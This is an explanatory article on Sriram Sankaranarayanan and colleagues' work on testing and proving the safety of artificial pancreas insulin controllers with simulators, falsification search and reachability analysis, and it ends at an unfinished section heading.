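# Sriram Sankaranarayanan's work on verifying and testing artificial pancreas controllers

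## The artificial pancreas and the problem of showing that it is safe

An artificial pancreas is a medical device for people with type 1 diabetes. It combines a glucose sensor under the skin, an insulin pump, and a control algorithm that uses the sensor's readings to set insulin delivery. Too much insulin can kill, and the device runs day and night with no expert watching it, so its makers and regulators need good evidence that the algorithm is safe. Sriram Sankaranarayanan, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Boulder, works on providing that evidence. His field is formal methods, the mathematical techniques for checking hardware and software against exact requirements.

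### Type 1 diabetes and the control loop

In type 1 diabetes the immune system destroys the beta cells of the pancreas, which make insulin. Muscle and fat cells need insulin to take up glucose, so without it they starve while glucose builds up in the blood. *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development*, a 2026 review, gives an estimate of 9.5 million cases worldwide in 2025.

Treatment means replacing the missing insulin in doses that keep blood glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL. Kushner, Bequette and colleagues describe the dangers of leaving this range in *Models, Devices, Properties, and Verification of Artificial Pancreas Systems*. Glucose below 70 is hypoglycemia, which deprives the brain of glucose and can cause seizures, coma or death, sometimes during sleep. Glucose above 180 is hyperglycemia, which damages the heart, kidneys, eyes and nerves, mostly over years. If insulin is badly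 lacking, high glucose can also come with ketoacidosis, in which the body breaks down fat instead and the blood turns acidic. Ketoacidosis develops faster and can be fatal if untreated.

Without automation, the person with diabetes manages their own insulin. A pump supplies basal insulin, which is delivered slowly in the background. Before a meal, the person estimates the carbohydrates, multiplies by a personal factor and orders a bolus, a single larger dose. They may order another if their glucose stays high. This can mean nine or ten glucose checks a day, and people miscount carbohydrates or forget a bolus.

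An artificial pancreas takes over some or all of this work. Every few minutes the algorithm receives a reading, computes a dose and sends a command to the pump, usually aiming for a glucose level between 80 and 120 mg/dL. The simplest version only stops the pump when glucose is low. A hybrid closed loop, the type the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first approved in 2016, adjusts background delivery by itself but leaves meal boluses to the user.

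Kushner and colleagues compare the controller's task to cruise control in a car with a sticking accelerator and no brake. A pump delivers insulin under the skin, and the insulin has to diffuse into the blood before it acts. Its effect peaks after about 75 minutes, and it stays in the body for three to five hours. If the controller responds to a surge in glucose with a proportional dose of insulin, that dose goes on lowering glucose for hours after the surge has passed. The effects of successive doses add up, so controllers keep a running estimate of insulin on board, the insulin already delivered that is still active.

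A healthy pancreas raises glucose by releasing the hormone glucagon. Some experimental devices deliver glucagon, but when Kushner and colleagues wrote, no form of it was stable enough for routine use in a pump. An insulin-only device cannot remove insulin it has already delivered, so it can only stop the pump and wait for the liver to release glucose.

The controller also relies on delayed glucose readings. The sensor measures glucose in the fluid between cells, which lagged behind blood glucose by 4 to 10 minutes in most of the studies reviewed in Kovatchev's *Automated closed-loop control of diabetes* (2018). Meals and exercise add to the problem because no sensor detects them directly. Ideally, people receive insulin before a meal so that it peaks at the same time as the glucose from the food. A controller that isn't told about the meal responds well after that ideal time. In one hotel-based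 trial with ten participants, glucose in the four hours after eating averaged 140.6 mg/dL when people announced their meals and 197.8 mg/dL when they did not.

### A simulated body

Developers cannot try out dangerous doses on patients, so they first test their algorithms on a mathematical model of a patient. The most widely used is the Dalla Man model, which Chiara Dalla Man and colleagues at the University of Padova published in 2006. It is a set of nonlinear differential equations with 10 state variables that change from minute to minute and about 40 parameters that describe the individual patient.

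In the model, food enters a stomach with two compartments, one for solids and one for liquids, and passes to the gut, from which glucose reaches the blood. The stomach empties at a rate that depends nonlinearly on how much it contains. The liver also adds glucose, but less as glucose and insulin rise. Glucose has two compartments, one for blood and the tissues that exchange glucose with it quickly, and another for slower tissues. The brain and red blood cells take up glucose at a constant rate regardless of insulin level, muscle and fat take up more when insulin is present, and the kidneys excrete some once glucose passes a threshold. Insulin also has two compartments, the liver and blood plasma, and another part of the model describes its slow absorption from under the skin.

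The data behind the original equations came from people without diabetes and people with type 2 diabetes, the more common form, in which the body still makes insulin. Researchers at Padova and the University of Virginia then built a type 1 version, the UVA/Padova simulator. Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues describe it in *In Silico Preclinical Trials* (2009). It has 300 virtual subjects (100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children), each with a different set of parameter values, and models of sensor error and of particular insulin pumps. They checked the virtual subjects against real patients in several ways, such as testing whether the simulator reproduced glucose traces from children in a clinical trial and from adults in whom doctors had induced moderate hypoglycemia.

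A simulator allows experiments that no ethics board would approve in people. Kovatchev and colleagues simulated a faulty pump delivering its whole 300-unit reservoir of insulin at full speed to each of three virtual subjects whose glucose had been steady at 110 mg/dL. The subject most sensitive to insulin fell to 70 mg/dL after 37.5 minutes, while the least sensitive took more than two hours, so the time available to notice such a fault varies widely between patients.

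The group asked the FDA to accept the simulator as a substitute for animal trials of control algorithms, and the agency agreed in January 2008. That April, it allowed a human trial of a controller based on simulations alone. Kovatchev and colleagues note that the FDA had accepted the simulator for certain preclinical experiments but had not approved it in the way it approves a product. Even so, Kovatchev reported ten years later that nobody had since used animals to design an artificial pancreas algorithm.

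An accepted simulator can rule out a bad controller, but a clinical trial still has to follow. Kovatchev (2012) notes in *Diabetes Technology* that a day of closed-loop control takes under two seconds to simulate, but stresses that good simulated performance does not guarantee good performance in the body. In the simulator's 2008 and 2013 versions, insulin sensitivity stayed the same all day, so the same meal produced the same glucose curve at breakfast and at dinner, as *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* (2026) points out. A 2017 version corrected this. Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues (2014), in *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator*, revised the model of glucose at low levels, where safety matters most, after new measurements of how insulin acts during hypoglycemia.

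A simulated trial usually works much like a clinical one. The developer picks a set of virtual patients, writes a schedule of meals, runs every patient through it, and reports figures such as the percentage of time glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL and the number of hypoglycemic events. The packaged simulator comes with 30 virtual patients, ten from each age group, according to *Efficient Closed Loop Simulation of Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas Systems*.

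In 2015, Cameron, Fainekos and colleagues pointed out in *Towards a Verified Artificial Pancreas* that this approach tests different patients under the same fixed protocol. A developer learns little from a run with a 75-gram dinner and a punctual bolus about what would happen with a 120-gram dinner, a bolus fifteen minutes late and a sensor that reads too high, and a real user will eventually face that combination. They proposed having a computer search the whole range of possible meals, bolus timings and sensor errors for the worst case.

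### Requirements, searches and proofs

Such a search needs an exact definition of "worst", so the group uses temporal logic, a formal language for requirements about time. It combines ordinary connectives such as "and" and "not" with the operators "always", "eventually" and "until", each of which can be given a time interval. One requirement is that glucose is always at least 70 from minute 100 to minute 700. Another, which concerns the software's behavior more than the patient's condition, is that if glucose falls to 70 or below, the pump must deliver nothing until glucose has stayed above 70 for ten minutes.

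No controller could meet the first of these requirements unconditionally. If someone takes a large bolus for dinner and then skips the meal, stopping the pump will not remove the insulin already in the body. A sensor that reads far too high can mislead any algorithm. Each requirement therefore comes with a usage scenario, which states the ranges of meals, boluses, timings and sensor errors within which it has to hold. In their 2015 study, Cameron and colleagues allowed, among other things, a dinner of 50 to 150 grams of carbohydrate, a bolus up to 15 minutes before or after it, and sensor errors of up to 20 mg/dL either way.

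Choosing these ranges takes judgment, because controllers pass easily when the ranges are narrow and cover few real nights, but every controller fails when they are very wide. People may also change how they eat once they have a new device, as Kushner and colleagues observe, so a scenario based on old habits can go out of date.

With a requirement and a scenario in place, a computer can simulate one evening and check the resulting trace, the record of glucose and insulin over time. A plain yes or no would be a poor guide for a search, since a thousand safe evenings would all look alike. Robustness replaces it with a number. For the requirement that glucose is always at least 70, the robustness of a trace is

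ρ = minimum over time of (G(t) − 70),

where G(t) is glucose at time t. A trace whose lowest value is 75 has robustness +5. One that falls to 60 has −10. A positive number means that the trace meets the requirement and a negative one that it breaks it. The size is a margin: every trace that stays within 5 mg/dL of the first one, at every moment, also meets the requirement. For "eventually" the minimum becomes a maximum, because one good moment is enough.

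The number doesn't reflect how long glucose stays low. A five-minute dip to 60 and a whole night at 60 both score −10, though the second is far more dangerous. Accounting for duration takes a separate requirement.

Falsification is the search for a trace with negative robustness. A program simulates an evening, computes the robustness, and passes it to an optimization routine, which picks new meals, timings and sensor errors that may lower it. This repeats until the program finds a violation or uses up its allotted simulations. The method doesn't require knowing the equations inside the simulator, so it works even with a model as complex as Dalla Man's. Cameron and colleagues acknowledge that its guarantees are weak. Any violation it finds is a definite fact about the model, but a search that finds none may have missed one. Even then, the designer can see from the lowest robustness reached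 how close the controller came to a violation.

A proof covers every trace. One way to get a proof is reachability analysis, which starts from a whole set of initial conditions and computes bounds on all the values that the model and controller can reach. If the lower bound on glucose never drops below 70, no meal or error within the scenario can cause hypoglycemia in that model. At the time of the survey by Kushner and colleagues, these tools could handle large systems of linear equations, but nonlinear systems were still a research problem, and the Dalla Man model is nonlinear. No one can build a tool that always finds either a proof or a violation. This follows from the halting problem, a classic result in computer science about questions that no program can answer in every case.

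The choice of method partly determines how detailed the patient model can be. Falsification can use a detailed model but may miss a failure, whereas proof misses no failures in the model but needs a simpler one. Either way, the result applies to a model of a patient, and the Dalla Man equations are hard to fit to any one person.

### The collaborators and the earlier pump studies

Sankaranarayanan came to this problem through infusion pumps, which deliver drugs at programmed rates in hospitals and homes. *Model-Based Dependability Analysis of Programmable Drug Infusion Pumps* (Sankaranarayanan, Homaei and Lewis, 2011) applies model checking, the systematic exploration of a system's possible behaviors, to combinations of software errors, mechanical failures and human mistakes. Safety engineers already had techniques for predicting the worst outcome of such faults, and the three researchers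 wanted to automate the analysis.

In a 2012 study, Sankaranarayanan and Georgios Fainekos turned to insulin dosing. They modeled the body's glucose regulation, the pump, and its user. The user, rather than an algorithm, still controlled the dosing, with a bolus calculator and the rules that doctors and diabetes educators teach. They then added device failures and common user errors, and used a robustness-guided search to look for the worst combinations and a statistical method to estimate how likely high and low glucose were.

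Replacing that human with an algorithm required other kinds of expertise. Fainekos, at Arizona State University, had helped develop the theory of robustness and led the development of S-TaLiRo, the software that carries out the searches. Faye Cameron (Fraser Cameron on papers up to 2015) and B. Wayne Bequette of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute were control engineers whose own insulin controllers had already been tested in trials with patients. David Maahs, first at the Barbara Davis Center for Diabetes in Denver and later at Stanford, had experience running such trials. Taisa Kushner, at Boulder, later worked on models fitted to individual patients' data.

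The US National Science Foundation funded the joint work from October 2014 to September 2017. *In-Silico Functional Verification of Artificial Pancreas Control Algorithms* (Sankaranarayanan, 2015) describes the project's plans. The team would build models of meals, activity and sensor faults from clinical data, look for smaller models of the body that proof tools could handle, and find failures in controllers and tune the controllers to remove them. It also wanted engineers and clinicians to be able to read the results without training in formal methods, and such tools to be used in certifying devices. The team chose controllers that were then in clinical evaluation as test cases.

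## Searching simulated nights for failures, 2015–2017

The group ran its falsification searches with S-TaLiRo, which runs inside the engineering software Matlab. An engineer gives the program a simulation of the controller and the patient, a requirement in temporal logic, and a range for every input that can vary, such as the size of dinner or the error in a sensor reading. S-TaLiRo picks a value from each range, simulates a night with those values, and passes the night's robustness to an optimization routine, which chooses the values for the next night.

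Cameron and colleagues ran three search routines in parallel in their 2015 study, because none is certain to find the worst night. Uniform random search draws every value without using earlier results. Simulated annealing alters the current night and keeps changes that lower the robustness, but occasionally accepts one that raises it to avoid getting stuck. The cross-entropy method simulates a batch of nights, selects those with the lowest robustness, and draws the next batch from similar values.

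### A PID controller overnight

Cameron and colleagues first tried the method on a PID controller, which sets its output from the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. They wrote the controller from published descriptions of a design by Garry Steil and colleagues. According to Kushner and colleagues, a commercial system is also based on this design. The design is a hybrid closed loop, so the user still orders the meal boluses.

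Every five minutes the controller computes a raw insulin rate:

r(k) = Kp × (G(k) − 100) + Ki × E(k) + Kd × D(k) − γ × B(k)

Here G(k) is the glucose reading at step k, and 100 mg/dL is the target. The other three quantities are:

- E(k) = E(k−1) + (G(k) − 100), the accumulated error
- D(k) = (G(k) − G(k−1)) / 5, the rate of change per minute
- B(k) = the sum of w(j) × i(k−j) for j from 0 to N, the insulin on board

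In the formula for B(k), i(k−j) is the insulin delivered j steps earlier, including boluses, and w(j) is the fraction of a dose still active after j steps. The gains Kp, Ki, Kd and γ are multipliers that set how strongly the controller responds to each quantity. The insulin term has a minus sign, so recent doses reduce the next one.

The pump cannot remove insulin, so a negative r(k) becomes zero. A rate above a fixed maximum becomes that maximum. Engineers call this limiting saturation. Kushner and colleagues warn that while the output stays at the maximum, the accumulated error E(k) can keep growing. E(k) then takes a long time to shrink, and the controller may keep delivering the maximum after glucose has fallen.

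Cameron and colleagues chose the gains by trial and error, starting from a published rule based on the patient's daily insulin needs. They present the controller as an illustration and say that better tuning would improve its results, so its failures aren't evidence against the commercial system.

Each simulated night starts at 7 pm. Dinner comes within the first hour, and a snack of up to 40 grams of carbohydrate may follow between 10 pm and midnight. The controller runs from about 8 pm until 7 am. From minute 100, the search also picks a separate error for each sensor reading, which adds 125 values. It controls about 130 inputs in all, none of which is a physiological parameter of the patient. The team tested six requirements.

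| Requirement (times in minutes after 7 pm) | Result | Worst night found | Search time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose at least 70 mg/dL from 100 to 700 | No violation | Lowest glucose about 75 | About 3,200 seconds |
| Glucose at most 350 mg/dL from 100 to 700 | Violated | Highest glucose 472 | Under 5 seconds |
| No insulin from the controller while glucose is 90 mg/dL or lower, from 100 to 700 | Violated | Insulin delivered at or below 90 | About 90 seconds |
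| Glucose at most 200 mg/dL from 600 to 700 | No violation | Highest glucose 180 | 3,500 seconds |
| No 180-minute stretch at or above 240 mg/dL, starting between 200 and 600 | Violated | Such a stretch | Under 3 seconds |
| No 150-minute stretch at or below 70 mg/dL, starting between 200 and 600 | No violation | 150 minutes at or below 85 | 3,550 seconds |

(A table in the later survey by Kushner and colleagues gives the limit of 350 as 300.)

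The search found very high glucose within seconds but no hypoglycemia in almost an hour. The range of boluses may explain much of this difference, which could otherwise suggest that the controller errs on the safe side. The range printed in the study is 0 to 0.01 units of insulin per gram of carbohydrate, about a tenth of ordinary dosing. At a common ratio of one unit per 10 grams, a dinner with 150 grams of carbohydrate needs 15 units, but the largest bolus in the printed range would be 1.5 units.

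High glucose is easy to find when every meal is so badly underdosed. The failure to find low glucose is weak evidence, because the search excluded large boluses, one of the main causes of hypoglycemia. The range may be a misprint, since *Formal verification of Artificial Pancreas* (Kumar, 2016) used 0.05 to 0.2 units per gram for similar nights. But Kushner and colleagues repeated the smaller range in 2019.

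If the printed range is right, the early-morning result is more impressive, because the controller brought glucose down to 180 or below by 5 am on every night in the search, even after dinners with almost no insulin. The sixth requirement adds little to the first, since a night with 150 minutes at or below 70 would almost always break both.

Sensor error is probably why the controller delivered insulin when glucose was below 90. The requirement applies to true glucose, but the controller receives only the sensor reading. If glucose is 88 and the sensor reads 20 too high, the controller receives a reading of 108, which is above its target, and may well deliver insulin.

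### The software of a controller in clinical trials

The PID controller was a reconstruction, so it could contain errors that the real device does not. The next study used the actual program of an overnight controller then in phase II clinical trials. In *Model-based falsification of an artificial pancreas control system*, Sankaranarayanan, Kumar and colleagues (2017) connected this program unchanged to a simulated patient and proposed modifications based on the violations they found. Suhas Akshar Kumar's master's thesis, which Sankaranarayanan supervised, describes the work in detail.

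The controller tries to prevent both low and high glucose. It developed from an earlier algorithm by Faye Cameron and others that could only stop the pump. The review *Combining continuous glucose monitoring and insulin pumps* reports a 42-night randomized trial of that earlier algorithm. Among adolescents and adults, the sensor read below 60 mg/dL at least once on 21% of nights with the algorithm and 33% without it. However, morning glucose was above 180 mg/dL more often with the algorithm, 27% compared with 21%. These averages show that patients benefited, but they provide little information about how the software behaves on its worst night.

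The controller's forecasts come from a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a changing quantity from noisy measurements. This one tracks two numbers, the glucose level g and its change from one reading to the next, d. Its model of the body is a straight line with random disturbances:

g(k+1) = g(k) + d(k) + disturbance

d(k+1) = d(k) + disturbance

Before each reading, the filter predicts its value. After the reading, it moves its estimates part of the way toward the measurement, by an amount that depends on how noisy the designer assumed the sensor to be.

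Suppose the estimate is 110 mg/dL and falling by 3 per reading, so the filter predicts 107 for the next reading. If the sensor reads 99, the new estimate might be 103 and falling by 4. The controller extends this trend 30 minutes ahead, which is six readings at five-minute intervals, so the forecast is 103 − 6 × 4 = 79.

The pump stops when the forecast is below 80 and restarts when it rises above 100. It can stay off for at most 120 minutes in any 150-minute period and 180 minutes a night. When the forecast is high, the controller adds insulin to the usual basal rate. If readings stop for 20 minutes or more, the filter's estimate drifts back toward 140. Another set of rules detects when a sleeper is lying on the sensor, which causes false readings, and alerts the user.

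Kumar used S-TaLiRo to search over 127 inputs, about 120 of them sensor errors of up to 20 mg/dL either way. He ran a uniform random search up to seven times for each of ten properties and found violations of eight.

Four properties concerned low glucose. In the most worrying violation, which the search found on five nights, the controller resumed basal insulin while glucose was at or below 70, even though the limits on shutoff time had not been reached. On other nights the controller added extra insulin and then stopped the pump within 30 minutes, or kept the pump off for less than 70% of the time that glucose was low. The search did not find the controller adding extra insulin when glucose was at or below 80, but it came close, with a case at about 90.

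Kumar also checked whether the pump could stop while glucose was 300 or higher, whether glucose could be at or above 180 for more than 70% of the night, and whether it could stay at or above 300 for over three hours. All three failures occurred in a single night. The meal bolus was too small, the controller did not add enough insulin to make up for it, and sensor errors caused the pump to stop.

The last three properties compared each night with the same night without the controller. Doctors can hardly make this comparison in a trial, because a patient's body is never in the same state twice, but a simulator can start both runs from identical conditions. Kumar found nights on which glucose became low with the controller but stayed above 80 without it. On others, time in the healthy range was less than 70% of what it was without the controller. The search found no night with glucose above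 300 under the controller and below 180 without it.

### Causes and repairs

Kumar identifies the pattern of sensor errors as apparently the most important cause of the violations. The 30-minute forecast helps to explain why. If glucose is steady at 65, but one reading is 20 too low and the next is 20 too high, the readings are 45 and 85. Taken at face value, glucose has risen by 40 in five minutes, and at that rate it would reach 325 in another 30 minutes. The filter damps such jumps, but the forecast multiplies any error left in the estimated change by six. Two errors in the opposite order can make high glucose seem about to collapse, which stops the pump.

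The thesis proposes adjusting the filter so that it responds less to noise. It also proposes requiring the glucose reading to pass a minimum level before the pump restarts or extra insulin begins, whatever the forecast. A filter that smooths more will also be slower to respond to a real fall, though, and a minimum level can delay insulin that the patient needs. Kumar reports no new search with these repairs in place, so the thesis doesn't establish that they remove the violations without causing others.

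Finding the cause of a failure is difficult when a failing night consists of 127 numbers. In *Analyzing Neighborhoods of Falsifying Traces in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Diwakaran and colleagues examine nights close to a failing one to measure how much each input contributes to the failure. Kushner and colleagues warn that this can require too much computation to be practical.

Simulating the patient was slow, and more detailed models are slower, so Kumar also tested the controller without a patient model. He fed it artificial glucose curves made of smoothly joined polynomial pieces, with values between 50 and 300 mg/dL and slopes of up to 5 mg/dL per minute. S-TaLiRo varied the points the curves passed through.

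The thesis reports violations of six of seven requirements. The controller added insulin and stopped the pump soon afterwards, as it had with the Dalla Man model. It also added insulin while glucose was falling fast, and at levels below 120 and below 100. In eight hours, the search found no case where it added insulin below 90.

One of the six should not count as a violation. The requirement as worded is that the pump must be off whenever glucose is below 70, but under the printed formula the pump must not be off at those times. The caption to the supposed violation describes a pump that is off while glucose is low, which is correct behavior. S-TaLiRo checks the formula it receives, so a mistake in translating a requirement into a formula can produce a false alarm or, worse, hide a real failure.

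These curves do not respond to insulin, so they cannot show what happens to a patient, and some may never occur in a real person. Kumar suggests looking for similar patterns in clinical data or showing the curves to an expert. The test shows that some faults can occur without unusual physiology. Because the curves are smooth, it also shows that the controller can add insulin and then stop the pump soon afterwards even when there are no large random jumps between readings.

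### From the simulated night to a real one

In both studies, each sensor reading could have any error within 20 mg/dL, regardless of the previous error. Kushner and colleagues say this treats the error as "adversarial", whereas a real sensor's errors are random. Kumar's search drew its errors at random but selected the worst night it tried. A violation therefore shows that some permitted pattern of errors makes the controller fail, but not how often a sensor would produce that pattern. Kumar concludes that the errors need more realistic constraints.

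The same treatment of noise can also hide failures. A badly calibrated sensor may read too high for hours, which could lead the controller to deliver too much insulin. Uniform random search draws each error separately, so it will almost never produce a long run of high readings. The chance that one error exceeds +10 is one in four, so the chance that all twelve readings in a given hour do so is (1/4)^12, or about one in 17 million. In the 2015 study, uniform random search produced the worst night in all three searches that found no violation. The nights it simulated almost certainly included no such run.

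Kumar notes that the patient model he used leaves out counter-regulation, the body's defense against low glucose through glucagon and other hormones. Type 1 diabetes often weakens this defense without removing it, so simulated glucose may fall further than a patient's would. But Kushner and colleagues describe a later revision of the simulator in which insulin-driven glucose uptake rises when glucose is low, which makes glucose fall further. The older equations lack this effect, so they can't be assumed to exaggerate the danger. These details matter more for predicting how low glucose will go than for finding violations in the controller's commands, such as resuming insulin at the wrong time.

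A search that finds no violation supports a numerical claim only if it draws its nights independently. If a share p of the nights it could draw would violate the requirement, the probability that n independent nights all pass is (1 − p)^n. This probability falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, which is therefore the 95% upper bound on p after n passes. A thousand passes would put the bound at about 0.3%, which still allows about one violation a year for someone who uses the device every night.

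This bound applies only to nights drawn the same way as the tested ones. Real people do not choose dinners evenly between 50 and 150 grams, and real sensor errors do not follow the search's distribution, so failures could be more or less common on real nights. Cameron and colleagues report how long their searches took but not how many nights they simulated, so readers cannot calculate such a bound for their results.

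The formula does not apply to simulated annealing or the cross-entropy method, because each choice of inputs depends on earlier results. A thousand simulated nights may all come from one small region of the possible inputs while the dangerous inputs lie elsewhere. Guided search can find a rare failure much faster than random sampling, but when it finds none, it gives no upper bound on how common failures are.

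## Proving bounds on glucose, 2017–2018

In *Formal Verification of a Multi-Basal Insulin Infusion Control Model* (2017), Chen, Dutta and Sankaranarayanan moved from search to proof. For one simple controller and one simulated patient, they computed bounds on glucose that hold for every night in a usage scenario. Sanjian Chen, Insup Lee and others had published a proof in 2015 for a controller used during surgery, but that proof left out meals and sensor errors.

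The 2017 controller switches between five preset insulin rates. It moves up to the next rate when the sensor reading rises to 80, 120, 180 or 300 mg/dL, and back down when the reading falls to 75, 115, 175 or 295. The 5 mg/dL gaps keep it from switching back and forth over tiny changes. Chen and colleagues designed it as a test problem for verification tools, not for patients, and it does not handle meal boluses.

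The scenario uses the Dalla Man model as the patient, with one published set of parameters. The patient, whose glucose is between 120 and 160 mg/dL, eats 50 to 90 grams of carbohydrate. The controller then runs for 12 hours, during which the patient eats nothing more and each sensor reading may be wrong by up to 10 mg/dL.

### Enclosing every trajectory

A simulation follows one trajectory, the path that glucose and the other variables take from one starting point. A flowpipe is a set that contains every trajectory from a range of starting points over a short period. Chen and colleagues computed flowpipes with Flow*, a program that Xin Chen and Sankaranarayanan had developed with Erika Ábrahám.

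Flow* represents each flowpipe as a polynomial plus an interval that bounds the polynomial's error. Suppose a quantity x falls at a rate equal to its own value, and starts at some x0 between 1 and 2. For times t from 0 to 0.2, every solution satisfies

x(t) ∈ x0 − x0·t + x0·t²/2 + [−0.0027, 0]

This one formula covers infinitely many solutions. Flow* computes similar formulas for every variable in the patient model, in steps of at most 0.2 minutes, and starts each step from the set reached in the previous step.

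Every five minutes the controller may change the insulin rate. At each of these decisions, the flowpipe contains a range of glucose values, and sensor error widens the range of possible readings. If the readings could fall on either side of a threshold, the algorithm splits the set and follows each part under its own insulin rate. The controller makes 144 of these decisions in a night, and repeated splitting could produce too many sets to track, so the algorithm merges sets that describe the same moment into one box, with a single interval for each variable.

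A box also contains combinations of values that no trajectory reaches, so the bounds can be too wide but never too narrow. An upper bound above 300 may therefore be a false alarm.

Chen and colleagues tested two sets of insulin rates:

| | Strategy I | Strategy II |
|---|---|---|
| Insulin rates, lowest to highest | 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1.4 | 0, 0.3, 0.7, 1.2, 1.5 |
| Glucose never below 70 mg/dL | Proved | Proved |
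| Glucose never above 300 mg/dL | Not proved, but simulations found no violation | Proved |
| Glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL in the last two hours | Not met | Not met |
| Computing time without sensor error | 239 seconds | 316 seconds |
| Computing time with sensor error | 264 seconds | 223 seconds |

These proofs cover every sequence of sensor errors up to 10 mg/dL, including sequences in which every reading is too high for hours, which a uniform random search would almost never produce. But the scenario is narrower than in the 2015 search, which allowed dinners of up to 150 grams and errors of up to 20 mg/dL. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a badly calibrated sensor can be wrong by much more than 10 mg/dL, but they do not expect any algorithm to perform well in that case.

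The proofs also depend on a simplified model of digestion. The original equations for the stomach and gut were hard to analyze with Flow*, so Chen and colleagues replaced them with a fitted curve, scaled to the size of the meal, for the rate at which glucose from food enters the blood. The curve matches the original to within about 0.03 mg/kg per minute for each gram eaten. With the printed coefficients, it peaks at about 0.10 in the same units, so the error could be almost a third of the peak.

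A proof about the original equations would have to include this error as an interval. Chen and colleagues left it out because the original equations themselves only approximate error-prone laboratory measurements. That is a reasonable view of the physiology, but it means the bounds have been proved only for the simplified model.

Later work builds the bound into the controller's design. *Glycemic Safety Tube* (2026) proves that a particular control law keeps glucose in a safe range, and insulin delivery between zero and a maximum, indefinitely rather than for 12 hours. The theorem requires limits on meals and estimation errors, a starting state close enough to the target, and a set of feasibility conditions. The proof assumes that a controlled quantity reaches the edge of its permitted range at some first moment, and derives a contradiction.

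### Why patients' records do not fix the parameters

The 2017 result applies to one virtual patient. Repeating it for a real person would require that person's parameters, which the usual records of glucose and insulin do not determine. According to the 2019 survey by Kushner and colleagues, 27 of the Dalla Man model's roughly 40 parameters are free. Some change over time, some have no biological meaning, and measuring others requires intrusive studies with radioactive tracers.

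Different parameter values can fit the same glucose record equally well. Suppose a 2-unit dose of insulin lowers glucose by 40 mg/dL. The body may have absorbed half of the insulin, with each absorbed unit lowering glucose by 40 mg/dL, or it may have absorbed 80%, with each absorbed unit lowering glucose by 25 mg/dL. In a nonlinear model with 27 free parameters, two sets of values can fit every recorded night but predict different glucose levels for a night with a larger dose.

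The group therefore tried models that predict glucose directly from earlier glucose and insulin, without representing the liver or the gut. In *A Data-Driven Approach to Artificial Pancreas Verification and Synthesis* (2018), Kushner, Bortz and colleagues fitted such models to 40 nights of records from each of 50 patients. The records came from a home trial of the algorithm that stops the pump when it forecasts low glucose.

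Those records have gaps that matter for safety. They cover only nights and don't include meals or exercise, so Kushner and colleagues discarded the first three hours of each night to reduce the effects of dinner. They also removed nights on which patients ate carbohydrates to treat low glucose, because the amounts were unknown. They acknowledge that this biases the models.

*A Randomized Trial of a Home System to Reduce Nocturnal Hypoglycemia* (Maahs, Calhoun and colleagues, 2014) gives an idea of how many nights were affected. It reports carbohydrate intake on 217 of 1,912 nights. The rate was 15% on nights without the algorithm and 8% on nights with it, which suggests that many of these snacks were treatments for low glucose. The models therefore had the least data about low glucose, which the analysis was meant to rule out.

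### Models that predict a range

Each model is a linear equation with an interval added:

G(t + p) ∈ a0·G(t) + a1·G(t − p) + b·I(t − q) + [L, U]

G is glucose, I is insulin on board, and p and q are time lags. The coefficients a0, a1 and b come from fitting the equation to the patient's data. Kushner and colleagues required a0 and a1 to be positive and b to be negative, so that more insulin always lowers the prediction. The interval from L to U allows for sensor noise and everything else the equation omits. They acknowledge that their assumption of linearity needs testing against other kinds of models.

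They fitted several models with different lags, because insulin acts over hours. If all the models are right, future glucose must lie in every predicted interval, so the combined prediction is the intersection of the intervals.

The study prints models for patient 1, fitted to six hours of one night. Two of them are:

- G(t + 60) ∈ 0.62·G(t) + 0.58·G(t − 60) − 16.08·I(t − 60) + [−28.22, 27.76]
- G(t + 120) ∈ 0.78·G(t) + 0.37·G(t − 120) − 17.12·I(t − 120) + [−18.89, 18.71]

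Both can predict glucose an hour from now. Suppose glucose was 150 mg/dL three hours ago, 160 an hour ago and 150 now, with 2 units of insulin on board at both earlier times.

The 60-minute model starts from now. Its central prediction is 0.62 × 150 + 0.58 × 160 − 16.08 × 2 = 153.6, with an interval of 125.4 to 181.4. The 120-minute model starts from an hour ago. Its central prediction is 0.78 × 160 + 0.37 × 150 − 17.12 × 2 = 146.1, with an interval of 127.2 to 164.8. The second interval lies inside the first, so it is also the combined prediction. The 60-minute interval alone would have included glucose values just above 180.

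The model that predicts further ahead has the narrower interval, which is odd because forecasts normally become less certain with time. The short record may be the reason. Fitting the 120-minute model at any moment requires glucose data from two hours before and two hours after, so a six-hour record leaves at most two hours of usable moments. A model with three coefficients can fit such a short stretch closely and still predict another night less well.

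### The controller as a set of constraints

Kushner and colleagues connected these models to the PID controller from the 2015 study and asked how high or low glucose could go within five hours. They treated this as an optimization problem. The unknowns are glucose, insulin on board and insulin delivery at every five-minute step, and the constraints are the patient's models and the controller's equations. The Gurobi solver finds the largest and smallest glucose values that satisfy every constraint. Analyzing one patient over one time window took about 0.6 minutes on average.

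Nearly all the constraints are linear. The exception is saturation, which keeps delivery between zero and the maximum rate. A linear constraint cannot express "if the command is negative, deliver nothing". The study therefore adds a variable w at each step that can only be 0 or 1, which makes the problem a mixed-integer program. With r as the raw command, u as the insulin delivered and M as the maximum rate, the constraints are:

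- u ≥ r
- u ≥ 0
- u ≤ r + M·w
- u ≤ M·(1 − w)

Suppose M is 2. If r is 1.2, w must be 0, because w = 1 would require u to be both at least 1.2 and at most 0. The constraints then force u to equal 1.2, which is correct. If r is −0.5, w must be 1, because w = 0 would require u to be both at least 0 and at most −0.5. The constraints then force u to equal 0, which is also correct.

However, the printed constraints fail for larger commands. If r is 3, the first constraint requires u to be at least 3 and the last requires it to be at most 2. If r is −3, the third constraint requires u to be at most −1, even when w is 1. No value of u works in either case. Gurobi would discard any night on which the raw command goes above M or below −M, instead of limiting the dose as the controller does. The constraints as printed therefore contradict a lemma in the study, which states that they reproduce saturation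 in every case.

The 2019 survey repeats the same constraints. Adding a second 0–1 variable for the upper limit and using a larger constant in the third constraint would fix them. The software may have been correct even though the printed constraints are not. If the software was also wrong, the computed bounds omit some nights with extreme commands, possibly including those with the most extreme glucose.

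### A new tuning rule

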